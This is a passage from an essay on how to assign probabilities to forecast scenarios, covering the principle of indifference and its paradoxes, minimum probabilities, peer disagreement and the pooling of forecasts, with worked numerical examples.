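where ln is the natural logarithm and a credence of zero adds nothing. This is also the logarithmic penalty that a person expects if she reports those credences honestly, so someone with high entropy is claiming to know little. Credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. The councillor's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the tram line have 1.03, and a third each gives 1.10.

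No other credences in three scenarios do better than a third each. The proof uses the fact that ln x is never greater than x − 1, and equals it only when x = 1:

H − ln n = Σ pᵢ ln(1 ÷ npᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(1 ÷ npᵢ − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

So entropy never exceeds ln n, and it reaches ln n only when every credence is 1/n. Under the principle of maximum entropy, one adopts the highest-entropy credences that fit what one knows. If the councillor knew only that "on time" had a probability of 0.6, she would divide the remaining 0.4 equally between the other two scenarios, giving 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

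Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives a third to each of three scenarios receives a penalty of 1.10 whichever one is true. With any other credences, she would receive a larger penalty if the scenario she thought least likely were true. Equal shares therefore minimize the worst possible penalty, and they also do so under Brier's rule. This gives a cautious person a reason to choose them even if she makes no claim about the evidence. But the same reasoning supports equal shares on whatever list she starts with, including a list of two scenarios.

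### The cube factory

The usual counterexample comes from the chapter "Indifference" in van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm, and we know nothing else about it. (His cubes are up to 2 cm, which makes no difference.) What is the probability that the next cube has a side under 1/2 cm?

Suppose all we know about a cube is that its side is between 0 and 1 cm. If equal ranges of length get equal probability, the probability that the side is under 1/2 cm is 1/2. A side under 1/2 cm also means a face area under 1/4 cm² and a volume under 1/8 cm³, so the probability is 1/4 if equal ranges of area get equal probability, and 1/8 if equal ranges of volume do. The answers differ because equal ranges of length don't correspond to equal ranges of area or volume. For example, sides between 0.9 and 1 cm cover 10% of the range of lengths but about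 27% of the range of volumes.

Keynes's restriction of equal probability to indivisible alternatives can't settle how to assign probabilities to ranges of length, because any range splits into two shorter ones. Maximum entropy can't settle it either, because its answer for a continuous quantity depends on which ranges one treats as equal to begin with.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a geometrical version in 1889. He asked for the probability that a randomly drawn chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/2 if all distances between the chord and the centre are equally likely. It is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle. Bertrand concluded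 that the question was badly posed.

White replies that such cases don't refute the principle. Divide the possible volumes into eight equal ranges, V1 to V8. A side under 1/2 cm is the same thing as V1, and a longer side is the same thing as "V2 or V3 or … or V8". The paradox assumes two symmetries:

- the evidence supports V1 exactly as much as "V2 or … or V8", from thinking about length
- the evidence supports V1 exactly as much as V2, from thinking about volume

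The evidence therefore supports V2 exactly as much as "V2 or … or V8". This is absurd, because the longer claim is true whenever V2 is true and also in six other cases. We derived this without using the principle of indifference, so at least one of the symmetries must be false.

The argument is valid if exactly equal support is transitive, and it moves the blame from the principle to the claims of symmetry. But it doesn't show which symmetry claim is false. Both looked plausible, and if an apparent lack of reasons to favor one scenario is such a poor guide to symmetry, we will seldom know when the principle applies.

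A critic can also deny that the evidence ever supported the scenarios exactly equally. Suppose a woman can't say whether her evidence favours a bridge in Lisbon being over 80 years old or a theatre in Oslo having more than 600 seats. She then gets a faint hint that the bridge is old. If the two claims had been equally supported, the hint would have made the bridge claim the better supported one. If she still can't rank them, her evidence for the two was hard to compare, which is no reason to give them equal credence.

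### Jaynes's symmetries

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel argues that Bertrand's paradox can be resolved in only two ways. One is to separate the problem into several questions, each with its own answer. Van Fraassen objects that this abandons the principle of indifference, because someone who has been told which quantity to spread probability evenly over no longer needs the principle. The other is to show that the original question has a single answer, as Jaynes tried to do.

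Jaynes applied indifference to problems instead of events. Bertrand doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so if his question has one answer, that answer must stay the same when the circle is enlarged or moved slightly. If random lines form chords whose midpoints are spread evenly over one circle (the assumption behind 1/4), the chords they form in an overlapping circle won't have evenly spread midpoints. The assumption behind 1/3 fails too, which leaves 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

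Jaynes had solved the problem for chords made by dropping straws. If we instead throw a dart at the floor and draw the chord whose midpoint is the dart's hole, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/4, not the 1/2 he found for straws. Moving or enlarging the circle again makes no difference. Symmetry gives a unique answer only after someone specifies how the chords are produced, which Bertrand had not done.

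For the cubes, the natural symmetry is that the unit of measurement shouldn't matter. A positive quantity must then be as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4 or between 4 and 8. Any two ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio get equal probability, so probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of the quantity. Statisticians call this a *log-uniform* prior.

Van Fraassen shows that giving equal probability to equal ratios of length can produce the same answer for length, area and volume. If a cube's side is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is under 2 cm is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 0.63. In terms of area, a face is between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability that it is under 4 cm² is ln 4 ÷ ln 9, which is also 0.63. Volume gives 0.63 again. But the factory in the original problem made cubes of any size down to zero. A length can be halved endlessly, and each range from a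 length to half that length would need the same probability, so the probabilities can't sum to one.

Mixtures cause worse problems. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. Van Fraassen, following Peter Milne, calculates the probability that it is at least half water. He gets 0.27 from a log-uniform prior over water's share of the total, and 0.5 from a log-uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water. The 0.27 is odd in itself, because the same reasoning about wine's share gives a probability of 0.27 that the glass is at least half wine. At least one of the two must be true, so their probabilities should add up to at least 1.

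Jaynes conceded that he couldn't solve this puzzle. He suspected that it leaves too much open for any prior to satisfy every symmetry, and Norton proves a result of that kind. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. We know just as much about y = 1 − x, so x and y should be equally likely to be below 0.2, and y is below 0.2 when x is above 0.8. We also know just as much about z = 1 − √(2x − x²), which falls from 1 to 0 as x rises and gives back x if we apply the formula twice. Since z is below 0.2 when x is above 0.4, x must be as likely to be above 0.8 as above 0.4, so the range from 0.4 to 0.8 has probability zero. Similar steps give zero to every other range.

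### Choosing which quantity to spread evenly

Most people will think z is a silly quantity that nobody needs to treat like x. The obvious fix is to say that some ways of dividing the possibilities are better than others.

Huemer discusses a case where this seems right. A stranger has a playing card in his pocket. It could be any of 52 cards, so the four of clubs gets a probability of 1/52. Someone could instead assign a third each to "a three", "a four" and "something else", then split "a four" equally between clubs and not clubs, which gives the four of clubs 1/6. Hardly anyone will take the second answer seriously, but this case is easy because we are familiar with decks of cards. Intuition is much less help with length and volume, or with whether "early end" and "no interest" should count as one possibility or two.

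Norton offers two objections to privileged lists. First, if something makes one list the right one, we might be too ignorant to know what it is, and the paradox returns. Second, two descriptions sometimes don't differ in any way that could matter. In van Fraassen's glass, equal shares over the ratio of wine to water give "at least half water" a probability of 0.1, and equal shares over the ratio of water to wine give "at least half wine" the same probability. Swapping "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other. Choosing a quantity that treats the liquids alike doesn't settle the probabilities, because there is more than one such quantity. Equal shares per cc of water give "at least 8 cc of water" a probability of 0.125, while equal shares over the logarithm of the ratio give it 0.18.

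Huemer makes a more principled proposal, which is to assign equal probabilities to the possibilities that explain the others. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that may hold red, blue and green marbles, and turns on a lamp if and only if the marble is red. The marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, so each colour has a probability of 1/3, and so does the lamp being on. It would be wrong to assign the lamp a probability of 1/2 of being on just because it is either on or off.

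Huemer applies the same rule to a journey. Sue drove 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If probability is spread evenly over the possible times, the chance that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. Spreading it evenly over the possible speeds gives 2/3 instead, because she would have had to average more than 66.7 miles per hour, and speeds above that make up two thirds of the range. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long she took.

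The marble example is convincing, but the journey example shows a gap in the rule, because knowing which fact explains the outcome doesn't tell us which scale to measure it on. Sue's *pace*, in minutes per mile, is the same fact as her speed and explains the journey time equally well. Spreading probability evenly over pace gives 1/2.

Another difficulty is that we need to know how the factory makes the cubes, and we started out knowing nothing about it. Length explains volume if a machine cuts the cubes to length, but volume explains length if it pours a measured amount of molten iron. Huemer allows that some cases have no explanatorily basic description, and that their probabilities may be indeterminate. When we don't know the deepest level of explanation, he recommends using the deepest one we know of and revising if we discover a deeper one.

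His main purpose was to explain how we can learn from experience, and equal shares over a complete list allow this only for some choices of list. Suppose a process produces A or B each time. If every possible sequence of results gets an equal share, the probability of another A is still 1/2 after a hundred A's in a row, so past results are not evidence about future ones. If the possible values of the underlying chance of A get equal shares instead, a run of A's makes the next A more probable, by a formula of Laplace's that comes up later with the record of past technologies.

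### When will it happen?

The same problem arises in forecasting when something will arrive. Suppose we know only that an event will happen between 1 and 100 years from now. A uniform prior gives every year the same probability, so the probability of a period is its length in years divided by 99. A log-uniform prior gives the period from year a to year b a probability of ln(b ÷ a) ÷ ln 100.

A third option is to treat the event as the end of a fixed amount of work. The speed of the work then explains the date, just as Sue's speed explains when she arrives. Huemer's treatment of her journey suggests assigning equal probability to equal ranges of speed.

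| Years from now | Uniform over years | Log-uniform | Uniform over speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 10 to 20 | 10.1% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| 40 to 50 | 10.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 90 to 100 | 10.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Date with even odds of an earlier arrival | 50.5 years | 10 years | 2 years |

A person who says "I have no idea, so I spread my probability evenly" could therefore mean that the event has a 9%, 50%, or 91% chance of happening by year 10.

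Symmetry can support either a log-uniform or a uniform prior over when an event will happen. The log-uniform prior treats the wait as a positive quantity with a natural zero, today, and gives the same answers in months as in years. The uniform prior treats the date as a point on a calendar where today has no special place. Both have drawbacks. With the log-uniform prior, the answer depends heavily on when the prior is drawn up. Suppose ten years pass without the event. The original log-uniform prior now gives a 30% probability that it happens in the next ten years, while a new one, running from one year ahead to the original end date, gives 51%. Anyone who keeps starting afresh in this way will keep expecting the event soon, however long it takes. With uniform priors the two figures are 11% and 10%, and they differ only because the new prior leaves out the first year.

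The end points also matter, and they are often guesses. If the latest possible date moves from 100 years to 1,000, the uniform probability for years 10 to 20 falls from 10% to 1%, and the log-uniform probability falls from 15% to 10%. If the latest date stays at 100 years and the earliest moves from one year to one month, the uniform prior barely changes, but the log-uniform probability of arrival by year 10 rises from 50% to 68%.

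If a forecaster defends one of these priors by saying something about the event, for example that it depends on a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, she is drawing on evidence.

### Balanced evidence and no evidence

Someone might give six outcomes 1/6 each because she knows a lot about them. Norton's *Problems for Probability* uses the example of dice, which we make as perfect cubes and roll vigorously so that each face has an equal chance. Her 1/6 for a six doesn't depend on how the outcomes are grouped. If she merges the other five faces into "not a six", that outcome gets 5/6 and the six keeps its 1/6. Someone with no evidence about six outcomes may also give each 1/6, but she has no comparable reason to keep 1/6 for one outcome when the other five are merged.

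Philosophers who defend "the" principle of indifference may mean either of two principles. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes a weaker principle, that evidentially symmetric claims should get equal credence, from a stronger one, which adds that when a person has no evidence, all the possibilities she recognises count as symmetric. It attributes the weaker principle to Keynes and White, and the stronger one to Richard Pettigrew. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, uses the name "principle of indifference" for a version of the stronger principle and reports that most philosophers reject it as an ideal of rationality.

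The cube factory example doesn't refute the weaker principle, but the principle is harder for a forecaster to apply. To justify giving 25% to each of the OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030, she has to show that the evidence for stalled progress is as good as the evidence for accelerating progress, not just that she can't think of a difference.

Norton accepts that complete ignorance calls for equal belief, but denies that this belief can be a probability. In the example of the man from France, Ireland or Great Britain, if we are completely ignorant, we should have the same degree of belief, *I*, in each of the three. But we are just as ignorant about whether he comes from the British Isles, so "Ireland or Great Britain" should also get *I*. If these were probabilities, *I* would have to equal *I* + *I*, which is true only if *I* is zero, and three zeros don't sum to one. Norton therefore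 thinks the principle of indifference is not paradoxical. It correctly describes a state of mind in which every claim that could be true or false gets the same degree of belief, and contradictions appear only if we add those degrees as though they were probabilities.

He supports this with a second argument, about negation. Suppose we are expecting a coded message and believe to degree I that its content, "sea", is true. We then learn that we had the wrong code book and that the message means "not sea". If we know nothing, our degree of belief shouldn't change. A probability of 1/2 would satisfy this for one claim, but not every claim can have probability 1/2, because "land and sea", "land but not sea" and "sea but not land" exclude one another and their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

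This diagnosis explains why every repair of the principle needed information about the factory, the straws or the event. Norton holds that equal probabilities are proper only when we know enough to identify the right list. But the state of ignorance he describes gives very little guidance. As he acknowledges, Bayes' theorem can't update it, and it doesn't provide a fair price for a ticket on the tram line.

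Huemer makes a related argument against refusing to assign probabilities before there is evidence. Bayes' theorem requires a prior probability, so without one, he argues, no amount of data can make a hypothesis probable. He allows that the argument has less force against someone who starts with rough limits on a probability.

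## Minimum probabilities and what disagreement justifies

Equal probabilities suit someone who has no reason to favour any scenario, but most people who look at a list do have a reason. Bostrom would give each of his three possibilities a non-negligible probability, but he doesn't say how high. A *bounded prior* makes this advice definite by keeping every scenario's probability above a stated minimum. This also keeps each probability below a maximum, so a person can strongly favour one scenario but can't be almost certain of it.

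There are three reasons to give every scenario a minimum probability: nobody can revise a probability of zero, the reasoning behind a confident estimate may contain a mistake, and informed people are often confident of different scenarios. These reasons support minimums of very different sizes.

### How to apply a minimum

Suppose a reader treats Bostrom's possibilities as mutually exclusive and assigns 0.96 to early end, 0.03 to no interest and 0.01 to a simulated majority. She then decides that no possibility should get less than 0.05. She could raise the two lower probabilities to 0.05 and subtract the added 0.06 from early end, which gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. But this discards her opinion that no interest is three times as probable as a simulated majority.

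A better method shrinks every credence by the same factor and then adds the minimum. With K scenarios and a minimum of e, a credence of p becomes

(1 − Ke) × p + e

With three scenarios and a minimum of 0.05, she multiplies each credence by 0.85 and adds 0.05, which gives about 0.866, 0.076 and 0.059. The order stays the same, and the credences still sum to one because the multiplication removes 0.15 in total and the additions restore it. No credence can exceed 1 − (K − 1)e, which is 0.90 here.

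She could get the same numbers by giving 85% weight to her own opinion and 15% to that of someone who assigns each scenario a probability of one third. In general, the weight on equal probabilities is Ke.

The logarithmic score shows what the minimum costs her:

| True scenario | Penalty before | Penalty after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early end | 0.04 | 0.14 | +0.10 |
| No interest | 3.51 | 2.58 | −0.92 |
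| Simulated majority | 4.61 | 2.84 | −1.77 |

The minimum makes her score slightly worse if her favourite scenario is true and much better if it isn't. By her original credences, she still expects to lose about 0.05, because the logarithmic score is strictly proper and reporting anything other than those credences worsens her expected score. The minimum helps only if those credences were too confident. If the two less likely scenarios keep their three-to-one ratio, it improves her expected score when the favourite's probability is below about 92%. So the minimum helps people whose 96% forecasts come true less often than that. Whether AI forecasters are among them depends on their record.

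The minimum applies to the prior, and evidence can push a scenario's probability below it. If she applied the minimum again after every update, she would have to keep 5% on scenarios that events had already ruled out.

### Zero cannot be revised

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name *Cromwell's rule* for the advice that only logical truths and falsehoods should be given a prior of 1 or 0. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it a prior of zero will still give it a probability of zero even if astronauts return with samples of the cheese.

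Lindley was content to assign a probability of one in a million to the moon being made of cheese. A probability of 5% would also satisfy Cromwell's rule. Suppose that each new piece of evidence is twice as probable if the moon is cheese as if it is rock. It would then take 20 pieces to raise one in a million to about one half, but only five to raise 5% above one half.

Some positive probabilities are zero in practice, though. Collider safety became a public question because critics feared that an accelerator might destroy the Earth, for example by making a black hole (*Safety of particle colliders*). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Someone who started at 10⁻⁴⁰ would need about 133 pieces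 of evidence, each favouring the hypothesis two to one, to reach even odds.

### When the argument may be wrong

A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ comes out of an argument, and the argument might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

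P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader allows one chance in a thousand that it is flawed, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

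To gauge how common mistakes are, Ord and colleagues use an estimate from a study of medical journals that editors would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Errors happen even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

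An analysis of an earlier collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. It needed about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Critics did find a gap. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers in a dangerous universe would also find themselves on a planet that had survived so far. The collider had been running for five years by then. (The corrected limit was lower than the original, at one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw doesn't always make things look worse.)

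Doubt about the argument behind a one-in-a-billion risk estimate can noticeably change the estimate only by raising it, because nearly every other probability is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers near-certainties. The objection that a flaw could hide a lower risk just as easily as a higher one is right for moderate probabilities, but there the correction hardly matters. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

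The formula for a minimum has the same structure. Ke is the probability that the reader's argument is worthless, in which case she gives every scenario an equal probability. A 5% minimum for each of three scenarios therefore implies a 15% chance that her argument is worthless. If she puts that chance at 1%, the minimum is only 0.33%, and her credence in a simulated majority rises from 0.010 to 0.013.

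A chance of 15% may be too high, since most flawed arguments aren't worthless, and a rounding error in a medical paper seldom reverses its conclusion. But the right figure depends on the argument. It seems defensible to use 15% for a theory of what posthuman civilisations want, which nobody has tested, but 15% seems very high for a collider analysis, because physicists have tested most of what goes into it. The possibility of error therefore supports a different minimum for each argument, and independent arguments for the same conclusion should lower it.

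### Choosing the list

A fixed minimum gives whoever writes the list a good deal of influence over the probabilities. With 20 scenarios, a 5% minimum forces everyone to assign equal shares whatever they think, and with 21 the minimums add up to more than 100%. Even with far fewer scenarios, a person can raise the probability of one by subdividing it. If the reader splits "simulated majority" into five versions according to who runs the simulations, its combined minimum rises from 5% to 25%.

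She can fix the total weight on equal shares instead of the minimum for each scenario. With a total of 15%, three scenarios have minimums of 5% each, and 20 have minimums of 0.75%. Splitting the simulated majority into five still raises its combined minimum from 5% to 10.7%, because it then gets five sevenths of the 15% instead of one third. But redrawing the list can never move a credence by more than 15 percentage points, whereas with equal shares alone it can move one by nearly 100.

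Keeping absurd scenarios off the list is harder. Nobody thinks "visitors from space finish the tram line" deserves 5%, so the rule has to apply only to *live* scenarios, the ones worth taking seriously, and someone has to decide which those are. If the reader gives an outlandish fourth scenario one chance in a thousand, listing it with a 5% minimum multiplies its probability by about fifty, while a slightly less credible scenario stays off the list and keeps its probability of about one in a thousand.

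The problem is worse when the stakes are high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is about when to heed warnings of disaster, considers the objection known as "Pascal's mugging", that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough imagined disaster could forbid almost anything. It replies that the objection has little relevance to AI, where people who warn of disaster claim probabilities that are far from tiny. That is a fair reply for AI, but a minimum probability makes the general problem more serious. We can normally give wilder stories lower probabilities, but we can't go below 5% for a story on a list with a 5% minimum.

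Ord and colleagues respond to a similar complaint, that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This suggests treating a scenario as live if somebody can describe how it would come about. Another test is whether some informed people believe it. Both tests are sensible, but they require judgement about mechanisms or about who is informed. We could avoid the jump at the edge of the list by raising the minimum gradually with a scenario's credibility, but such a minimum is hard to distinguish from an ordinary credence.

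### Confident people who disagree

If informed people are evenly split between three scenarios and each person gives 96% to a favourite, at least two thirds of them are confident of something false. This proves that the group is overconfident but not that any particular member is, and each member may think the others are mistaken.

Philosophers study this problem by imagining *epistemic peers*. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equal in general intellectual virtues, such as intelligence and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) instead says that you count a friend as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed.

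Elga defends the *equal-weight view*, on which you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race. You are confident that horse A won, and she is equally confident that horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, you would have some evidence that you are the better judge. After a hundred such disagreements, you would think you had been right in about 70 of them and conclude that you were a much better judge, without checking any results. Elga thinks this is absurd, and that it would be just as absurd if you really had judged the races better.

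Giving two people's judgments equal weight doesn't always mean treating their answers as equally likely. In an example that Elga takes from David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably trust her own answer because, before doing the sum, she would have said that if her friend's answer seemed insane to her, the friend had probably made a mistake. Elga's rule is that your confidence after a disagreement should match the confidence you would have had beforehand, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances can include how silly the other answer looks, but not the reasoning behind your own.

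Christensen (2009), in *Disagreement as evidence*, says that the main division among writers on the subject is over a single principle, which places such a restriction on using your own reasoning. Supporters say that without it you could dismiss people simply because they disagree with you, while opponents say that your reasoning may be the best evidence you have.

The equal-weight view seems to require people to give up every controversial opinion. Elga replies that we have fewer peers than we think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it. If Ann sets aside her views on all those other topics too, Elga says, too little of her outlook remains for her to have a definite opinion of Beth's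 reliability.

Disagreements about whether advanced civilisations survive are probably more like this than like splitting a bill, since they involve views about war, technology and human nature. But Elga's reply supports a confident person less than it may seem to, because he says only that the equal-weight view gives no verdict on the larger disagreement between Ann and Beth, not that Ann may keep her opinion unchanged.

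### Kelly's objection

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view lets people's opinions override the evidence behind them. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If they average their probabilities, both end at 0.5, even if the evidence strongly supports 0.2. The peer who read the evidence correctly then has to move as far as the peer who misread it.

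In another of his cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but both peers misjudge it and start at 0.7 and 0.9. Once they split the difference, they are supposed to be reasonable in holding a credence of 0.8. It seems too easy for two misreadings of the evidence to produce a rational belief.

A defender can point out that Elga's view, unlike Kelly's version of it, doesn't in general tell people to average their probabilities. Opinions of 0.7 and 0.9 might justify something other than 0.8, depending on how often such pairs are right. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) examines how hard it is to state the view precisely in terms of credences. But Kelly's worry remains, because whatever number the two opinions justify, the original evidence still matters only through those opinions.

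In his earlier paper, Kelly took the stronger position that which of two peers is reasonable usually depends on whose conclusion the evidence supports. By 2011 he rejected the idea that the peer who is right can ignore the other. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound and she knows it, but colleague after colleague studies it independently and declares it unsound. She would be unreasonable to stay practically certain that it is sound. And if the verdict of the whole profession should lower her confidence, then even the first colleague's should lower it a little.

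Kelly calls his later position the *total evidence view*. What someone should believe depends both on the original evidence and on what peers made of it. When two peers reach opposite conclusions from strong evidence, both should end up on the side that the evidence favours, but with less confidence than the evidence alone would justify. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more, and with enough of them the original evidence hardly matters. (*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly by insisting that the position of two disagreeing peers is symmetrical.)

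I find Kelly's cases convincing about what makes a belief reasonable, but they are less useful to someone who has to choose a probability. She can't tell by introspection whether she is the one who read the evidence correctly. On the total evidence view, she should move her probability towards her peer's, but the view doesn't specify how far.

The reader may not need to decide between Kelly and Elga to justify a minimum of 5%. Suppose she assigns the three scenarios probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, and an equally well-informed person assigns them 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96. If she gives his opinion a weight of w, her probability for the third scenario becomes 0.01 + 0.95w. A weight of just over 4% raises it to 5%, and equal weight raises it to 48.5%. So anyone who gives such an opponent's opinion even slight weight will reach the minimum. If he is her peer, 5% may be far too low.

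But neither of them believes the second scenario, and its probability stays at 0.03 whatever weight she chooses. Disagreement is a reason to set a minimum probability for scenarios that informed people believe, but not for the other scenarios on the list.

### Combining the forecasts

A panel that has to publish a single forecast needs a rule for combining its members' probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014) compare several in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. A *linear pool* averages the members' probabilities for each scenario. A *geometric pool* multiplies them and takes a root (the square root for two people, the cube root for three), then divides each result by the sum across all scenarios so that the final probabilities add up to one.

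Suppose two forecasters have opposite favourites and both give the middle scenario a low probability. For the geometric pool, the square roots of the products of their probabilities are 0.095, 0.090 and 0.095, which sum to 0.280.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Forecaster B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Linear pool | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
| Geometric pool | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

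The linear pool preserves the disagreement, with two favourites and an unlikely middle scenario. The geometric pool makes all three scenarios almost equally likely. It gives the middle one 32%, although both forecasters gave it 9%, because it is the only scenario that neither of them thinks is very unlikely.

If the panel merges the second and third scenarios before pooling, forecaster A assigns 0.90 to the first scenario and 0.10 to the merged one, while forecaster B assigns 0.01 and 0.99. The linear pool still gives the first scenario 0.455. The geometric pool gives it about 0.23 instead of 0.34, although neither forecaster has changed her mind.

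With a linear pool, the probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give that event, so nobody can alter it by adding or removing other items. When there are more than two scenarios, only linear pools have this property and also return the shared opinion when everyone agrees completely. Dietrich and List count this property as a defence against manipulation of the result through the agenda. But they also see it as a drawback that the panel's probability for "snow or wind" can't depend on what its members think about snow and wind separately, even if the two are unrelated.

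The geometric pool has a different property, *external Bayesianity*, which means that the panel gets the same answer whether its members update on shared news before or after they pool. Suppose some news is four times as probable under the third scenario as under either of the others. With linear pooling, the third scenario gets 0.51 if A and B update before they pool, but 0.77 if they pool first. With geometric pooling, it gets 0.67 in either order.

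The linear pool behaves like this because it treats the two forecasts as rival theories. B's forecast gave the news a much higher probability than A's did, so updating the pool raises the weight on B from 50% to 78%. If the members update separately before pooling, each keeps half the weight however badly she predicted the news. A panel that thinks only one forecaster has understood the situation, but doesn't know which, should therefore use a linear pool and update it after pooling. The formula from Ord and colleagues combines a sound argument and a flawed one in the same way.

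### Tiny probabilities and shared evidence

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which pools forecasts from language models, notes that geometric pooling is sensitive to probabilities near zero. In the example, if B lowers the first scenario's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 and adds the difference to the third, the first scenario's linear share falls only from 0.455 to 0.450, but its geometric share falls from 0.34 to 0.05. If anyone gives a scenario zero, its geometric share is also zero, and if every scenario gets a zero from somebody, the geometric pool is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for people who give every possibility a positive probability.

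Minimums are therefore useful in practice because they prevent a forecaster from vetoing a scenario by exaggerating her doubts about it. If both forecasters apply the 5% minimum before they pool, B's change lowers the first scenario's geometric share only from 0.39 to 0.37.

The choice of pool also depends on what the forecasters know. If everyone has studied the same evidence, Dietrich and List favour the geometric pool. But suppose two climate experts have separate private evidence, and each piece alone raises the probability of an event from 0.5 to 0.9. Together, the odds of nine to one multiply to 81 to one, a probability of about 0.99, whereas averaging would leave the experts at 0.9. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) covers both cases with one family of rules for yes-or-no questions. Each rule converts every probability into the logarithm of its odds, multiplies it by a weight,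 and adds the results. For two people, weights of one half give the geometric pool, which is exactly right when both reports repeat the same evidence, and weights of one multiply the odds, as in the climate example.

Most panels are somewhere in between. Their members have read many of the same papers, but each also knows some things the others don't.

### Which pool is more accurate?

Averaging almost any group of forecasts is better than choosing one at random. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which runs an AI forecaster five times on each question, proves that the Brier penalty of the average probability is never worse than the average penalty of the separate runs. A single run can still beat the average by luck. The proof supports the arithmetic mean, but the paper averages the logarithms of the odds instead, only because that worked better on its test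 questions.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that small changes to the averaging made little difference. With ten AI forecasts per question, the simple mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, and a mean that drops the extreme forecasts had 0.1142. Adding another AI system to investigate and resolve the disagreements helped substantially more. Among human forecasters, the geometric mean of the odds has tended to beat the plain average on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A panel with a long enough record can learn weights from its past forecasts instead of assuming equal ones, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does for both linear and log-odds pools.

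This evidence modestly favors geometric methods on yes-or-no questions. It is weak evidence about a panel split between opposite ends of a list, because repeated runs of one AI system have much more in common than people with rival theories do, and a yes-or-no question has no middle option whose probability geometric pooling could raise.

In the three-scenario example, the linear pool's penalty under the logarithmic score is 0.29 lower than the geometric pool's if either forecaster's favourite comes true, but 1.27 higher if the middle scenario does. The geometric pool therefore has a lower average penalty if the middle scenario comes true in more than about 19% of such disagreements, even though both forecasters give it a probability of 9%.

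## Ranges of probability and room for unlisted scenarios

Equal shares, minimum shares and pooled forecasts all assign one exact probability to each scenario on a fixed list. Some philosophers object to the exact probabilities and think someone with little evidence should have an *imprecise credence*, a range or set of probabilities such as 0.2 to 0.6. Others object to the fixed list and would reserve some probability for scenarios nobody has described, because people often fail to think of what actually happens. This second objection strengthens the first, since an undescribed scenario is especially hard to assign an exact probability to.

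### The case for a range

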